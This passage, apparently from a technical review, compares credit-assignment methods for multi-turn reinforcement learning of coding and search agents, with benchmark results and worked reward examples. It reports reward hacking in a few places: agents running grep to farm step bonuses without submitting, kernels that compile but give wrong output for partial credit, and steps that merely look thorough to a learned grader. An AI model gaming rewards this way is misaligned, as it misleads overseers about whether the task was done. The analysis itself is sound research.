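GiGPO outperformed both GRPO and PPO with a critic in two environments where states recur. With a 7-billion-parameter model, it succeeded on 90.8 percent of tasks in the household simulation ALFWorld, compared with 77.6 percent for GRPO and 80.4 percent for PPO. In WebShop, it succeeded on as much as 75.2 percent, compared with 66.1 percent for GRPO and 68.7 percent for PPO. Its extra computation took about half a second of a six-minute training step.

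In ALFWorld, more than 65 percent of states turned up more than once. A repository with its files, processes and transcript almost never returns to exactly the same state, and without repeated states GiGPO reduces to GRPO. Cui, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *SWE-MILE*, therefore had to define states loosely to test GiGPO on bug fixing. They treated two moments as the same state if equal numbers of tests passed and the agent had found and opened the same relevant files. The agent trained with GiGPO solved 58.4 percent of SWE-bench Verified, compared with 58.2 percent for GRPO.

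The loose definition also discards information needed for foresight. Code with a duplicated fix and code with a shared function count as the same state if they pass the same number of tests.

### Bonuses that cancel out

Designers can also add rewards during the rollout. Potential-based shaping does this with a potential, $\Phi(s)$, a number for how promising a state looks. The agent earns a bonus for each move from a state $s$ to the next state $s'$:

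$$F(s,s') = \gamma\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$$

Ng, Harada and Russell proved in 1999 that such bonuses leave the best policy unchanged. A rollout with three steps, from $s_0$ to $s_3$, shows why. Its discounted bonuses add up to

$$\big(\gamma\Phi(s_1) - \Phi(s_0)\big) + \gamma\big(\gamma\Phi(s_2) - \Phi(s_1)\big) + \gamma^2\big(\gamma\Phi(s_3) - \Phi(s_2)\big) = \gamma^3\Phi(s_3) - \Phi(s_0)$$

The terms for $s_1$ and $s_2$ cancel. If the potential of a finished task is always 0, only $-\Phi(s_0)$ remains, and this is the same for every attempt because they all start at $s_0$.

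In this invented example, $\gamma = 1$ and $\Phi(s_0) = 0$. The quick edit soon looks promising but breaks refunds and eventually fails. The shared function shows little promise until it is finished.

| Path | Φ after turns 1, 2 and 3 | Shaping bonuses | Final reward | Return with shaping | Return if Φ itself is the bonus |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quick edit | 0.6, 0.6, 0 | +0.6, 0, −0.6 | 0 | 0 | 1.2 |
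| Shared function | 0, 0.1, 0 | 0, +0.1, −0.1 | 1 | 1 | 1.1 |

With shaping, the quick edit gains 0.6 at the first turn and loses it at the end, so the shared function still gets the higher total reward. In the last column, the designers give the agent a bonus for being in a promising state and never subtract it. The quick edit then gets the higher total reward, although it fails the task.

Shaping can still speed up learning because each turn gets its own feedback. If $\Phi$ equals the true value function, the reward plus the bonus equals the advantage that a perfect critic would give.

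### Bonuses that make an agent short-sighted

Sun, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Stabilizing Long-term Multi-turn Reinforcement Learning with Gated Rewards*, showed that ordinary step bonuses can go badly wrong. They trained Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct to fix bugs in at most 15 turns. At each turn, the agent earned 0.1 points for a well-formed response, 0.1 for a tool call that ran, and 0.2 for using the shell, the editor or the submit tool. For the final result, it received 10 points for a working fix, 0 for a wrong one, −1 for an empty patch and −2 for never submitting.

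If these rewards simply add up, an agent that runs fifteen harmless shell commands and never submits earns 15 × 0.4 − 2 = 4 points, while one that submits a wrong patch after five turns earns 2. A working fix earns far more than either, but the model solved only 0.2 percent of SWE-bench Verified (one task in 500) at the start, so it almost never received that reward.

Over 100 training steps, the total reward kept rising while the share of tasks in which the agent submitted anything fell from 47.6 percent to 1.4 percent. The agent kept running the search command `grep` until it ran out of turns. Training still summed rewards over the whole trajectory, but so much of the return came from step bonuses that the agent did best by choosing each action for its immediate reward.

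Sun and colleagues' solution is a gate that counts the bonuses only if the final result clears a threshold, which in the main experiment meant submitting a non-empty patch. The share of tasks with a submission then rose to 93.8 percent after 75 steps. But the agent had changed code before submitting in only 22.4 percent of tasks, so most submissions were empty. This fits the reward, which penalizes an empty patch one point less than no submission. The share of bugs fixed stayed at 0.2 percent.

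The gate therefore prevented the collapse but did not make the model better at programming. A stricter gate, which gave bonuses only for working fixes, slowed the rise in submissions and code changes. When Cui and colleagues tried gated rewards on a much more capable model, it solved 57.9 percent of SWE-bench Verified, about the same as with GRPO. Neither group measured the quality of early decisions.

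### Credit from a known answer

A good potential rises when the agent makes real progress. *TRACE* (Tao, Peng and colleagues, 2026) introduces one for agents that answer difficult questions by searching documents. After every tool call, a frozen copy of the original model reads the transcript so far and computes its probability of writing the correct answer, which is known during training.

Let $\bar{\ell}_k$ be the average log-probability of the answer's tokens after $k$ tool calls. The remaining gap is $d_k = -\bar{\ell}_k + \epsilon$, where $\epsilon$ is a small constant. The credit for the next tool call is

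$$\delta_k = \log \frac{d_k}{d_{k+1}}$$

A step that halves the gap always earns $\log 2$, or about 0.69, whatever the gap's size. Suppose a search leaves the gap at 4, opening a document reduces it to 2, and finding a passage in it reduces it to 0.5. The credits are 0, 0.69 and 1.39. Their sum is $\log(4/0.5)$, which depends only on the first and last gap, so useless extra searches can't raise it.

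The search got nothing in this example, although the agent could not have opened the document without it. TRACE therefore gives each call a weighted average of its own credit and that of the next few calls. With a window of three calls and a discount of 0.8, the search gets

$$\frac{0 + 0.8 \times 0.69 + 0.64 \times 1.39}{1 + 0.8 + 0.64} \approx 0.59$$

This averaging credits preparation, but the cancellation is no longer exact. Training adds the result, at a low weight, to the usual advantage for the final answer.

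On BrowseComp-Plus, a benchmark of hard search questions, a 4-billion-parameter model scored 30.0 percent with GRPO and 35.6 percent with TRACE. A 30-billion-parameter model went from 36.4 to 42.6 percent. With moderate windows, the smaller model scored 34.7 and 35.6 percent, but with the longest window tested it scored 28.9 percent, worse than with no turn-level credit. Crediting a turn for distant progress evidently adds noise from later turns that had little to do with it. Each result comes from a single training run, so the smaller differences may be due to chance.

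Tao and colleagues did not test the method on coding and doubt that it carries over directly. A search question has one short answer, but many patches can fix a bug. If the reference patch duplicated the rounding code, an agent that wrote a shared function might lose credit because its work made the reference patch less likely.

### Milestones in a repository

For software, Cui and colleagues replaced the known answer with two signs of progress. One is whether the agent has found the relevant files, which they identify from the reference patch or the dataset's annotations. Each relevant file scores 0.2 once its name appears in search results and 1 once the agent has read it. The average score over all relevant files is $\Phi^{\text{navi}}$.

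The other sign is the state of the hidden tests. Let $p$ be the share of broken tests that the agent has fixed and $b$ the share of working tests that it has broken. Then

$$\Phi^{\text{veri}} = p - 0.1 \cdot \mathbf{1}[b > 0] - 0.5\,b$$

The middle term subtracts 0.1 as soon as anything breaks. The overall potential is $\Phi = 0.05\,\Phi^{\text{navi}} + 0.2\,\Phi^{\text{veri}}$, and each turn's reward is the change in $\Phi$ that it causes.

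To record which tests pass after each edit, the training software repeats the agent's edits in a second sandbox and runs the hidden tests there while the agent continues working. The agent never sees the results. This added only about two seconds to an average rollout.

Suppose the billing program's hidden tests include one broken invoice test and 20 working tests, one of which covers refunds. The reference patch changed `invoice.py` and `refund.py`.

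| Turn | Φ afterwards | Change |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Search lists both files | 0.010 | +0.010 |
| 2. Agent reads `invoice.py` | 0.030 | +0.020 |
| 3. Edit fixes invoices, breaks refunds | 0.205 | +0.175 |
| 4. Agent runs the tests | 0.205 | 0 |
| 5. Agent reads `refund.py` | 0.225 | +0.020 |
| 6. Edit fixes refunds | 0.250 | +0.025 |

Each turn also receives a fifth of the later changes, discounted by a factor of 0.9 per turn. Training adds this process credit, along with a penalty for badly formatted output, to the advantage from the final result.

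The fraction of one-fifth can bias training towards short-sighted edits, because shaping leaves the best policy unchanged only if later bonuses count in full. Here, the quick edit at turn 3 gets a process credit of about 0.18. If the agent had instead spent turn 3 writing a shared function and turn 4 making both files use it, turn 3 would change no test results and would get only 0.2 × 0.9 × 0.2, or about 0.04, even though both routes end with every test passing. The bias may be slight in practice, since the final result has more weight in training than these small credits.

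Cui and colleagues trained Qwen3.5-9B with this method and, under the same conditions, with their own versions of several others:

| Method | What it adds to the final result | SWE-bench Verified | SWE-bench Pro | Turns on Verified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | – | 53.6% | 30.8% | 79.6 |
| GRPO | Nothing | 58.2% | 33.9% | 113.5 |
| Gated rewards | Bonuses for valid tool use | 57.9% | 34.1% | 107.4 |
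| GiGPO | Comparison of actions from matching states | 58.4% | 34.7% | 93.5 |
| GraphGPO | Distance to success in a graph of all rollouts | 59.9% | 35.1% | 91.4 |
| SWE-TRACE | Grades from a language model | 60.5% | 36.6% | 117.3 |
| SWE-MILE | Changes in milestones | 63.8% | 39.3% | 81.8 |

SWE-MILE scores 5.6 points higher than GRPO on SWE-bench Verified and 5.4 points higher on SWE-bench Pro, a harder benchmark. Not all of this gain comes from the milestones, since SWE-MILE without them still reached 59.4 percent on Verified and 34.7 percent on Pro. Every score is the best among checkpoints tested every five training steps, which somewhat inflates the results for all the methods.

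Removing the credit for later changes lowered scores by 2.4 points on SWE-bench Verified and 1.0 on SWE-bench Pro. This is modest evidence that rewarding turns for the progress they prepared helps. But the evaluation covered only final success, the number of turns and the length of responses. An agent that finishes in 82 turns instead of 114 may have chosen a better approach early, or may have wasted fewer turns.

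Cui and colleagues also trained a 35-billion-parameter model to write whole repositories from a specification, where the agent has to choose the architecture itself. On NL2Repo-Bench, the model scored 25.7 percent before training, 28.0 percent with GRPO and 33.1 percent with SWE-MILE. The potential here is the number of passing tests, and a single turn gets credit for at most three new ones, even if it makes thirty pass. This cap stops single turns from dominating training, but it also favours a string of small additions over groundwork that makes many tests pass at once. Cui and colleagues again measured only the finished programs.

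### Grading steps with a model

Tests reward a good design only once the code works. A process reward model, which scores individual steps, could in principle reward it earlier. Developers can train such a model on human labels or on how often continuations from a step succeed, or they can prompt a language model to judge each step against a list of criteria.

SWE-TRACE, which is unrelated to TRACE, uses criteria written for each task. In Cui and colleagues' version, Qwen3.8-27B wrote the criteria and graded the rollouts, and training combined its scores with the final test result. The agent scored 2.3 percentage points higher on SWE-bench Verified than with GRPO, and 2.7 points higher on SWE-bench Pro. It also took more turns than with any other method in the comparison. Cui and colleagues again measured only final success and length, so the grades may have improved the agent's early choices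 or just encouraged more careful checking.

A learned grader's scores can drift away from what solves the task, and an agent may then learn to produce steps that look thorough whether or not they help.

A fixed rule avoids that problem but applies to far fewer tasks. *Klear-AgentForge* (Klear Team, Kuaishou, 2025) combined rewards for whole trajectories with a step reward on tasks whose correct tool calls are known in advance. The agent gets 1 if its next call matches the known one in every detail and 0 otherwise. This step reward gives frequent feedback, but it is single-turn training again, and any foresight has to come from whoever wrote the correct sequence. It also can't be used for a bug with many possible fixes, because there is no single correct sequence to match.

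### Predicting the result before the end

A grader can also judge an unfinished attempt as a whole and predict whether it will succeed. In *Before the Rollout Ends* (2026), Yao, Zeng and colleagues used such predictions to avoid running rollouts to the end:

1. Before training, a stronger model, GPT-5.6 Sol, compares old successful and failed attempts at each task and writes weighted criteria that tell them apart.
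2. During training, the agent makes several attempts at a task, and each one stops after 40 turns.
3. A judge model scores every attempt against the criteria, using only what has happened so far.
4. If the attempts are too similar to rank, the software discards the group.
5. Otherwise, an attempt's advantage is its score minus the group's average.

Qwen 3.5 9B was trained and tested on three different splits of SWE-bench Verified, each with 250 tasks for training and 200 others for testing. The model solved 44.5 percent of the test tasks before training, 49.7 percent after training on full rollouts with test results, and 51.6 percent after training on predictions. The prediction method used 52.7 percent fewer tokens during training, although that figure excludes the work of collecting the old attempts and writing the criteria. Part of the saving came from discarding fewer groups for lack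 of a signal, 9.9 percent compared with 34.3 percent when the reward came from tests. The 1.9-point gain over training on full rollouts is small, and the margins of error don't include differences between training runs.

A third version ran every rollout to the end and used the real test result, but trained the model only on the first 40 turns. It scored 49.8 percent, so training on the later turns had added no measurable improvement. Yao and colleagues also found that the model's choices were more varied in the first 40 turns than in the next 40, and that agents rarely abandoned a wrong first idea about the cause of a bug. These findings suggest that much of what training can change is in the early turns, at least for this model and this small set of tasks.

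The predictions were not very accurate. When two attempts at a task had different test results, the judge ranked them correctly 60.9 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for guessing. Some of the disagreement between the judge and the tests may be useful, since a good start can end in failure because of a later mistake. Yao and colleagues did not measure how well the scores reflect the value of an early decision, because one finished rollout shows only one of many ways an attempt could have continued. Their evidence that training improved early decisions is therefore indirect, and the gain they report is in final success.

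Stopping at turn 40 also shortens the training horizon. Later events count only if the criteria were written with them in mind, much as a human rater can consider later consequences when labelling a single response. Of 1,891 criteria that Yao and colleagues analysed, 48.2 percent concerned implementation, 29.0 percent testing and checking, and 22.5 percent exploration and diagnosis. Only 0.3 percent concerned risks beyond whether the code works, the category that would most naturally cover the drawbacks of a second copy of the rounding rule.

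## Single-turn and multi-turn training compared on the same tasks

Every method of assigning credit assumes that passing later rewards back to earlier turns is worth the extra effort. Researchers can test this by training two copies of one model on the same tasks, scoring one copy on single responses and the other over several turns. Besides having a longer horizon, the second copy practises reading feedback and usually trains on more text. How much researchers can learn about myopia from the comparison depends on which of these other differences they held fixed.

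### Three attempts at a programming problem

In *RLEF*, Gehring, Zheng and colleagues (2024) trained two of Meta's Llama 3.1 models, with 8 and 70 billion parameters, on competitive programming. The model writes a program and, if the program fails a public test, receives the results and tries again, up to three programs in all. The reward is 1 if the last program passes every public and private test and −1 if it fails any. A response without valid code is penalized by 0.2. Rewards are not discounted, so the final reward counts as much for the first program as for the last.

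The single-turn version used the same training loop but ended each episode after one program. It dropped the penalty for invalid code, since an invalid program fails anyway. Every model was then tested both with one submission chosen from three independent programs and with one conversation of up to three programs, with feedback in between.

| Model | Training | Test set, independent | Test set, with feedback | Validation set, independent | Validation set, with feedback |
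|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8B | None | 11.6 | 10.5 | 9.4 | 8.9 |
| | Single-turn | 9.9 | 10.9 | 10.3 | 10.2 |
| | Multi-turn | 9.5 | 16.0 | 16.2 | 17.2 |
| 70B | None | 25.9 | 27.5 | 25.6 | 25.9 |
| | Single-turn | 27.3 | 32.9 | 28.3 | 31.1 |
| | Multi-turn | 30.3 | 40.1 | 25.8 | 37.5 |

*Percentage of problems solved. "None" means no training beyond the released model.*

With feedback, multi-turn training was clearly best for both models. Gehring and colleagues write that single-turn training hurt the 8B model on the test set, but it lowered the score only for independent programs, from 11.6 to 9.9, and raised it slightly with feedback. The 1.7-point drop is about three problems out of 165, and multi-turn training lowered the independent score just as much.

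Single-turn training raised the 70B model's score on tests with feedback by 5.4 points, although the model saw no feedback during that training. Multi-turn training raised it by 12.6 points. Some of the benefit of multi-turn training may therefore come from practice at competitive programming in general.

Another run separates the effect of a longer horizon from the effect of feedback. Gehring and colleagues trained the 8B model to write three programs in sequence without seeing any test results. The reward still depended on the last program, so the horizon was still three turns, but the model solved 10.9 percent of the problems in the test set, the same as after single-turn training. On the validation set it solved 12.2 percent, 2 points more than after single-turn training but 5 points less than after multi-turn training with feedback. This suggests that multi-turn training with feedback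 mainly taught the 8B model to use test results, although an early program has few ways to help a later one if nobody runs it.

### Why single-turn training stalled on GPU kernels

Baronio, Marsella and colleagues (2025), in *Kevin*, trained a model to write CUDA kernels, which are small programs that run on Nvidia's graphics processors. Each task gives a reference computation written in PyTorch, a common machine-learning library, and asks for a kernel that does the same thing faster. They used 180 tasks for training and 100 others for testing. A kernel's score is

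$$S = \mathbf{1}[\text{correct}] \times \left(0.3 + \frac{T_{\text{baseline}}}{T_{\text{kernel}}}\right)$$

where the two $T$s are the running times of PyTorch and of the kernel. A correct kernel that matches PyTorch's speed scores 1.3, one that takes half the time scores 2.3, and an incorrect one scores 0.

Baronio and colleagues started with QwQ-32B, a 32-billion-parameter reasoning model. In single-turn training it wrote 16 kernels per task at each step, and the average reward stopped rising after about 50 steps. They think this happened because the model couldn't refine its kernels. Many were one syntax or compilation error away from working but scored 0, so training discouraged them as much as kernels that were nowhere near working. The model also learned to prefer safe kernels to ambitious ones.

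Suppose, for illustration, with invented numbers, that a safe kernel always works and scores 1.3. An ambitious one scores 3.3 when it works, but it works on the first attempt only one time in five, so it averages 0.66. If the model can fix half of the failures in a second turn, the ambitious kernel works 60 percent of the time and averages 1.98. Single-turn training therefore favours the safe kernel, while training that counts the second turn favours the ambitious one. The ambitious choice is better only because the model can repair it, so foresight and recovery are hard to separate here.

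Baronio and colleagues did not test their explanation directly. When they gave partial rewards for kernels that compiled or ran, the model learned to write kernels that compiled but gave wrong results.

### How to reward a turn

In the multi-turn version, the model makes 16 attempts at each task, with four turns in each. After every turn it learns whether its kernel compiled and gave the right output, and how fast it ran. Each turn is a separate training example with its own reward, and Baronio and colleagues considered three ways to set that reward:

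- **The turn's own score.** This gives no credit to a poor kernel that leads to a good one.
- **The best score in the trajectory.** Every turn gets the same reward, whether or not it contributed to the best kernel.
- **A discounted sum of the present and later scores.** This is the ordinary return, $r_t + \gamma r_{t+1} + \gamma^2 r_{t+2} + \dots$, with each kernel's score as the reward.

They also tried a version that takes the largest of the discounted scores instead of their sum.

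One of the trained model's attempts shows the difference. The task was to combine a 3D convolution with three simpler functions. The first kernel ran at 1.06 times PyTorch's speed and the second didn't compile. In the third, the model reordered the loops to read memory more efficiently, which slowed the kernel to 0.61 times PyTorch's speed. It tried the same idea again at the fourth turn and reached 1.19 times. If training had included these four turns, the rewards would have been:

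| Turn | Speed | Own score | Best of trajectory | Sum, γ = 0.4 | Sum, γ = 0.8 | Maximum, γ = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.06x | 1.36 | 1.49 | 1.60 | 2.71 | 1.36 |
| 2 | Didn't compile | 0 | 1.49 | 0.60 | 1.68 | 0.95 |
| 3 | 0.61x | 0.91 | 1.49 | 1.51 | 2.10 | 1.19 |
| 4 | 1.19x | 1.49 | 1.49 | 1.49 | 1.49 | 1.49 |

With the sum and $\gamma = 0.4$, the slow third kernel earns about as much as the fast fourth one that it led to.

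Baronio and colleagues tested the sum and the maximum with $\gamma$ at 0.4 and 0.8. The sum with $\gamma = 0.4$ worked best over eight turns, although it did worse than the alternatives at the first turn. The maximum with $\gamma = 0.8$ worked better when the model had fewer turns. They chose $\gamma = 0.4$ for the final model. This setting is still fairly short-sighted, because a score three turns later counts for only 6.4 percent of its value, compared with 51 percent at $\gamma = 0.8$.

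A lower $\gamma$ may have worked better partly because it penalised late turns less for being late, so the result doesn't necessarily mean that writing kernels takes little foresight. Training compared each reward with the average for all 64 kernels written for the task, whatever turn they came from, and an earlier turn's reward includes more later scores. If every kernel in a rollout were equally good, the first turn would still get 1.6 times the reward of the last at $\gamma = 0.4$ and almost 3 times at $\gamma = 0.8$. In the table, the fourth kernel is the fastest but has the lowest reward at $\gamma = 0.8$.

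### What the extra turns added

Baronio and colleagues gave each model 128 kernels per test task and divided them between separate attempts and turns in different ways:

| Model | 128 attempts, 1 turn | 32 attempts, 4 turns | 16 attempts, 8 turns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multi-turn RL | 0.65x, 76% | 1.02x, 83% | 1.10x, 82% |
| Single-turn RL | 0.70x, 73% | 0.81x, 79% | 0.85x, 82% |
| Before training | 0.42x, 54% | 0.47x, 52% | 0.53x, 57% |

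*Average speed of the best kernel for each task, relative to PyTorch, and percentage of tasks with at least one correct kernel.*

With eight turns, the two trained models solved the same number of tasks, but the multi-turn model's kernels were faster on average. The single-turn model's kernels were slightly faster when the models had only one turn, though they were less often correct. Going from one turn to eight raised average speed by 0.45 for the multi-turn model and 0.15 for the single-turn model, so multi-turn training gave a speed advantage only when the model could revise its work.

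Although the multi-turn model had the higher average, each model beat PyTorch on 43 percent of the tasks when given eight turns. The multi-turn model reached at least 1.5 times PyTorch's speed on 20 percent of tasks and the single-turn model on 16 percent, a difference of four tasks.

The two training runs also differed in the amount of data. Multi-turn training used 64 kernels per task at each step, compared with 16 for single-turn training, and allowed longer responses from step 30 on. It ran for 40 steps, while the single-turn run lasted 50. The extra data probably doesn't fully explain the difference in results, because increasing the attempts per task from 16 to 64 in multi-turn training brought no significant further gain in speed.

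### Removing only the later rewards

A sharper test keeps the turns and the feedback but stops later rewards from training earlier turns. Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026) ran this test in *Dr. Kernel* on kernels written in Triton, a higher-level language for graphics processors. They first trained a model with 8 billion parameters to imitate five-turn attempts by GPT-5, then applied reinforcement learning with up to three turns per attempt. The standard run used a discount factor of $\gamma = 1$. A second run changed only $\gamma$, to 0, and a third allowed only one turn.

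The standard run had the highest overall share of kernels that were correct and at least as fast as PyTorch. Its first kernels were also better than the single-turn model's, and setting $\gamma$ to 0 made first kernels substantially worse. Liu, Xu and colleagues conclude that later rewards encourage better early kernels because all later versions build on them.

This is strong evidence that later rewards can change what a model does at its first turn, but it is less clear that the change is foresight. With $\gamma = 0$, training rewards the first kernel only for its own score, which is exactly what a first-turn test measures. A far-sighted model might accept a slightly worse first kernel that is easier to improve, but here the first kernels were better straight away.

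One possible explanation is that later rewards provide more training signal for the first turn. If all 16 first kernels for a task fail, they provide no signal at $\gamma = 0$. At $\gamma = 1$, the failed kernels that lead to working ones in later turns get credit.

The disagreement with *Kevin* may come partly from how each project computes advantages. Liu, Xu and colleagues compare each return only with returns from the same turn of other attempts, so a high $\gamma$ doesn't penalise late turns. Other results on first attempts are also mixed. In *MURPHY* (2025), passing later rewards back mainly improved revisions after feedback and left first attempts largely unchanged. *MusaCoder* (2026), another kernel project, starts with single-turn training, then anchors the multi-turn reward to the first response to keep the model from relying too heavily on later repairs.

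In all of these projects, the model can replace its whole program at the next turn. *COBALT* relies on this when it optimises each program greedily.

### Trajectories without reinforcement learning

Multi-turn training also exposes a model to a different kind of text, full of tool output, checks and corrections. Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *3DCodeFactory*, measured the effect of such text without reinforcement learning. They collected 5,045 tasks in which an agent writes code to build 3D objects and scenes. They had a stronger model, DeepSeek-V4.1 Flash, work through each task over many turns, and kept attempts that scored well for appearance, function and match to the specification.

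They then trained one version of Qwen3.8-27B to imitate the complete trajectories and another to imitate only the final code, using the same tasks, optimiser, learning rate and batch size. A third version imitated complete trajectories that they had not filtered for quality. They tested the models on BlenderWorld, a benchmark of scene building in the 3D program Blender, where the overall score is the average of the completeness and refinement scores.

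| Training data | Completeness | Refinement | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 57.70 | 48.34 | 53.02 |
| Final code only | 62.46 | 54.30 | 58.38 |
| Unfiltered trajectories | 74.27 | 53.45 | 63.86 |
| Filtered trajectories | 78.43 | 61.83 | 70.13 |

Training on final code alone raised the score by 5.36 points, and including the earlier turns added another 11.75. Even unfiltered trajectories produced better results than final code from filtered ones, but only on completeness. Much of what the model learned from the trajectories may have been to keep working. Before training, it often stopped before finishing the scene, with a median of 85 turns. The median rose to 160 after training on filtered trajectories and to 178 after training on unfiltered ones.

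The model also began checking its work earlier. It first viewed a rendered image 12.8 percent of the way through a task, down from 30.5 percent. It copied this habit from a teacher, with some help from the filter, which favoured attempts that ended well. The habit looks like foresight, because an early check brings no reward by itself and helps only in later turns, but no reward from later turns trained the model to do it.

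The comparison used the same tasks for both kinds of training, but not the same amount of text. An average trajectory has about 1.09 million tokens, far more than its final code. Training on final code also prepares a model poorly for a test in which it works turn by turn. The 11.75-point difference therefore partly reflects more training data and a closer match between training and test.

Training on trajectories without reinforcement learning doesn't always help. Gehring and colleagues collected 313,639 successful attempts from the 70B Llama model and trained both it and the 8B model to imitate the final, correct program in each, with the earlier attempts and feedback as context. On the test set, the 8B model's score fell from 10.5 to 10.0 percent and the 70B model's from 27.5 to 27.2, while reinforcement learning raised them to 16.0 and 40.1. The 70B model's attempts may have offered too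 few good examples of using feedback, since feedback had raised its own test score by only 1.6 points over independent attempts. By contrast, DeepSeek-V4.1 Flash scored 76.08 on BlenderWorld, well above the model that imitated it.

### Multi-turn data that made a model worse

Liu, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *On Effectiveness and Efficiency of Agentic Tool-calling and RL Training*, found that training on multi-turn data can make a model worse at multi-turn tasks. They trained two copies of Qwen3-4B to call software tools, one on about 700 single-turn examples and the other on about 700 multi-turn examples. On the multi-turn part of BFCL, a tool-calling benchmark, the model scored 22.7 before training, 20.2 after single-turn training and 15.9 after multi-turn training.

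Their explanation is that the multi-turn examples were noisy. Errors build up over a conversation, and an early call labelled as correct may be a poor decision that causes trouble later. They also found that both sets of examples had little in common with the benchmark. The benchmark's own tasks have an average similarity of 0.132 to each other, while the multi-turn examples scored 0.063 and the single-turn examples 0.065. A poor match could explain why neither set helped, but not why the multi-turn set did more damage, since the two sets scored almost the same.

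The two sets differed in other ways. Liu, Qian and colleagues removed single-turn examples that the model always solved, but used the multi-turn examples as released. Only the single-turn reward required the model's reasoning to follow a fixed format. These effects are small compared with the effect of the instructions. A more detailed system prompt, without any training, raised the multi-turn score from 22.7 to 37.2.

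More importantly, the training used a single-response objective on longer histories, not trajectory RL. The model received a fixed history, wrote the next call, and earned 1 if the call matched the known answer and 0 otherwise. Rewards from later turns were never credited to earlier ones. The result is therefore a reason to check the quality of multi-turn data, but it isn't evidence against training over a longer horizon.

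### Testing the first program separately

Neither the final success rate nor the gain from each added turn can show whether a model's choice of first program depended on how it would affect later turns. For example, two models could have identical scores at every turn, solving 30 percent of problems at the first and 60 percent by the third, even though one had become better at fixing whatever it wrote and the other had started writing programs that are easier to fix. Even a higher success rate at the first turn is ambiguous, because a model can become a better programmer without taking later turns into account.

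An experimenter could separate these causes by having one model continue from another's first program. Gehring and colleagues ran half of such an experiment. They gave failed first programs from the 8B model trained on single turns to a separate model trained to repair them. This raised the share of problems solved from 10.9 to 12.6 percent on the test set and from 10.2 to 14.8 percent on the validation set. The model trained on multiple turns solved 16.0 and 17.2 percent, respectively.

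Better repair alone therefore closed about a third of the gap on the test set and two-thirds on the validation set. The rest could come from better first programs or from repairs that the separate repair model had not learned to make. Running that model on the multi-turn model's first programs would help distinguish these explanations.

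## When optimising one response at a time is enough

The strongest argument for single-turn training depends on one-step recoverability, meaning that a good next response can always make up for a bad one. In *Multi-Turn Code Generation Through Single-Step Rewards*, Jain, Gonzalez-Pumariega and colleagues (2025) use this property in µCODE, a method that trains a model for multi-turn work with single-turn rewards. *COBALT* relies on the same property.

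### Why later turns can cancel out

In both projects, the model writes a complete program $y$ for a problem $x$, sees test results and tries again. Let $R(x,y)$ be the program's test score, from 0 to 1. This score doesn't depend on earlier attempts, so the best next program is the same whatever the model wrote before. The best possible return from the next turn onwards, $V^*_{\text{next}}$, is therefore also the same. For any history $h$,

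$$Q^*(h,y) = R(x,y) + \gamma V^*_{\text{next}}$$

$$V^*(h) = \max_{y'} R(x,y') + \gamma V^*_{\text{next}}$$

Subtracting the second line from the first gives the optimal advantage:

$$A^*(h,y) = R(x,y) - \max_{y'} R(x,y')$$

Both scores lie between 0 and 1, so $-1 \le A^*(h,y) \le 0$. If the best program scores 1 and the model writes one that scores 0.3, the mistake lowers the total score by exactly 0.7. The single-response objective leaves out the term for later turns, but that term is the same for every program, so it cancels.

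Jain and colleagues write the condition as $A^* \le 1$, which every task satisfies because an optimal advantage is never positive. *COBALT* gives the more useful lower bound of −1, but this is still a weak test. If an agent gets a single reward of 0 or 1 at the end of a task, no action can reduce the expected reward by more than 1, even an irreversible one such as deleting the only copy of the customer records. Greedy training is safe because $V^*_{\text{next}}$ is the same for every program, which the bound alone doesn't guarantee.

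The derivation also assumes an optimal agent, which already knows the right program and has nothing to learn from a failed test. A real model may need the failure to find its mistake, so its first program can matter because of what the model learns from testing it. In *Dr. Kernel*, the model could fully replace its earlier Triton kernels, but it still performed worse when training ignored later rewards.

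### How the two methods train a model

µCODE trains a generator, which writes programs, and a verifier, which scores them:

1. The generator attempts each training problem over several turns, and the software adds every program and its test result to a growing collection.
2. The verifier learns to score correct programs above incorrect ones. It sees the problem and the program, but not the earlier turns.
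3. For each problem, the software finds the program in the collection with the highest verifier score.
4. The generator learns to write that program from every history collected for the problem, whether the history contains no failed programs or several.
5. The process repeats with the improved generator.

Jain and colleagues trained Llama models with 1 and 8 billion parameters on 374 short Python problems. They compared µCODE, which uses single-turn rewards, with imitation of trajectories that had ended in a correct program. When it wrote one program per turn, the 8B model solved 62.3 percent of one test set with µCODE and 57.7 percent with imitation. On another test set, µCODE did worse, at 57.9 percent against 59.8 percent. They did not compare µCODE with multi-turn reinforcement learning, so the results don't show whether single-turn rewards work as well.

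COBALT uses reinforcement learning, but the model being trained writes only one program at a time:

1. A reference model, already trained with single-turn reinforcement learning, makes 16 attempts at each contest problem, with up to three programs per attempt.
2. The software discards attempts that never produced a correct program, along with problems that were too easy. It keeps at most four attempts per problem.
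3. It cuts the stored attempts into partial trajectories. For example, one might stop after the first program's test results and another after the second's.
4. The model being trained reads a partial trajectory and writes 16 versions of the next program.
5. Hidden tests score each version, and GRPO compares the scores. The attempt doesn't continue from any of them.

The model therefore sees multi-turn histories, but its objective still covers only one turn.

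This removes the wait for long rollouts, since the software can generate all the next programs in parallel. *COBALT* estimates about 17 seconds per training example on four GPUs, compared with 27 seconds on eight GPUs for a multi-turn method. The estimate excludes the time spent collecting the stored attempts.

### Results on contest problems

*COBALT* takes its multi-turn comparison scores from *Beyond Binary*, by Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026). They trained the same starting model, Qwen3 8B, over four turns with GRPO and with their own method, VeRPO. VeRPO adds a score for each turn's program to the reward for the whole trajectory.

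| Training | First program | Fourth program |
|---|---|---|
| Multi-turn GRPO | 28.4 | 30.5 |
| VeRPO | 29.1 | 33.1 |
| COBALT | 26.8 | 34.9 |
| COBALT after single-turn RL | 28.0 | 34.6 |

*Percentage of LiveCodeBench problems solved. *COBALT* numbers the first program as turn 0 and the fourth as turn 3.*

COBALT started lower than multi-turn GRPO but gained more over three revisions (8.1 points versus 2.1). One would expect this pattern from a method that trains the model to make the next repair.

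The final lead of 4.4 points over GRPO is weaker evidence than it looks. It amounts to about eight of COBALT's 175 test problems, and *COBALT* describes the comparison as uncontrolled because the two projects used different training problems and settings. The test problems may also have differed, since COBALT's date from January to April 2025, while Wang and colleagues give a range from May 2023 to April 2025.

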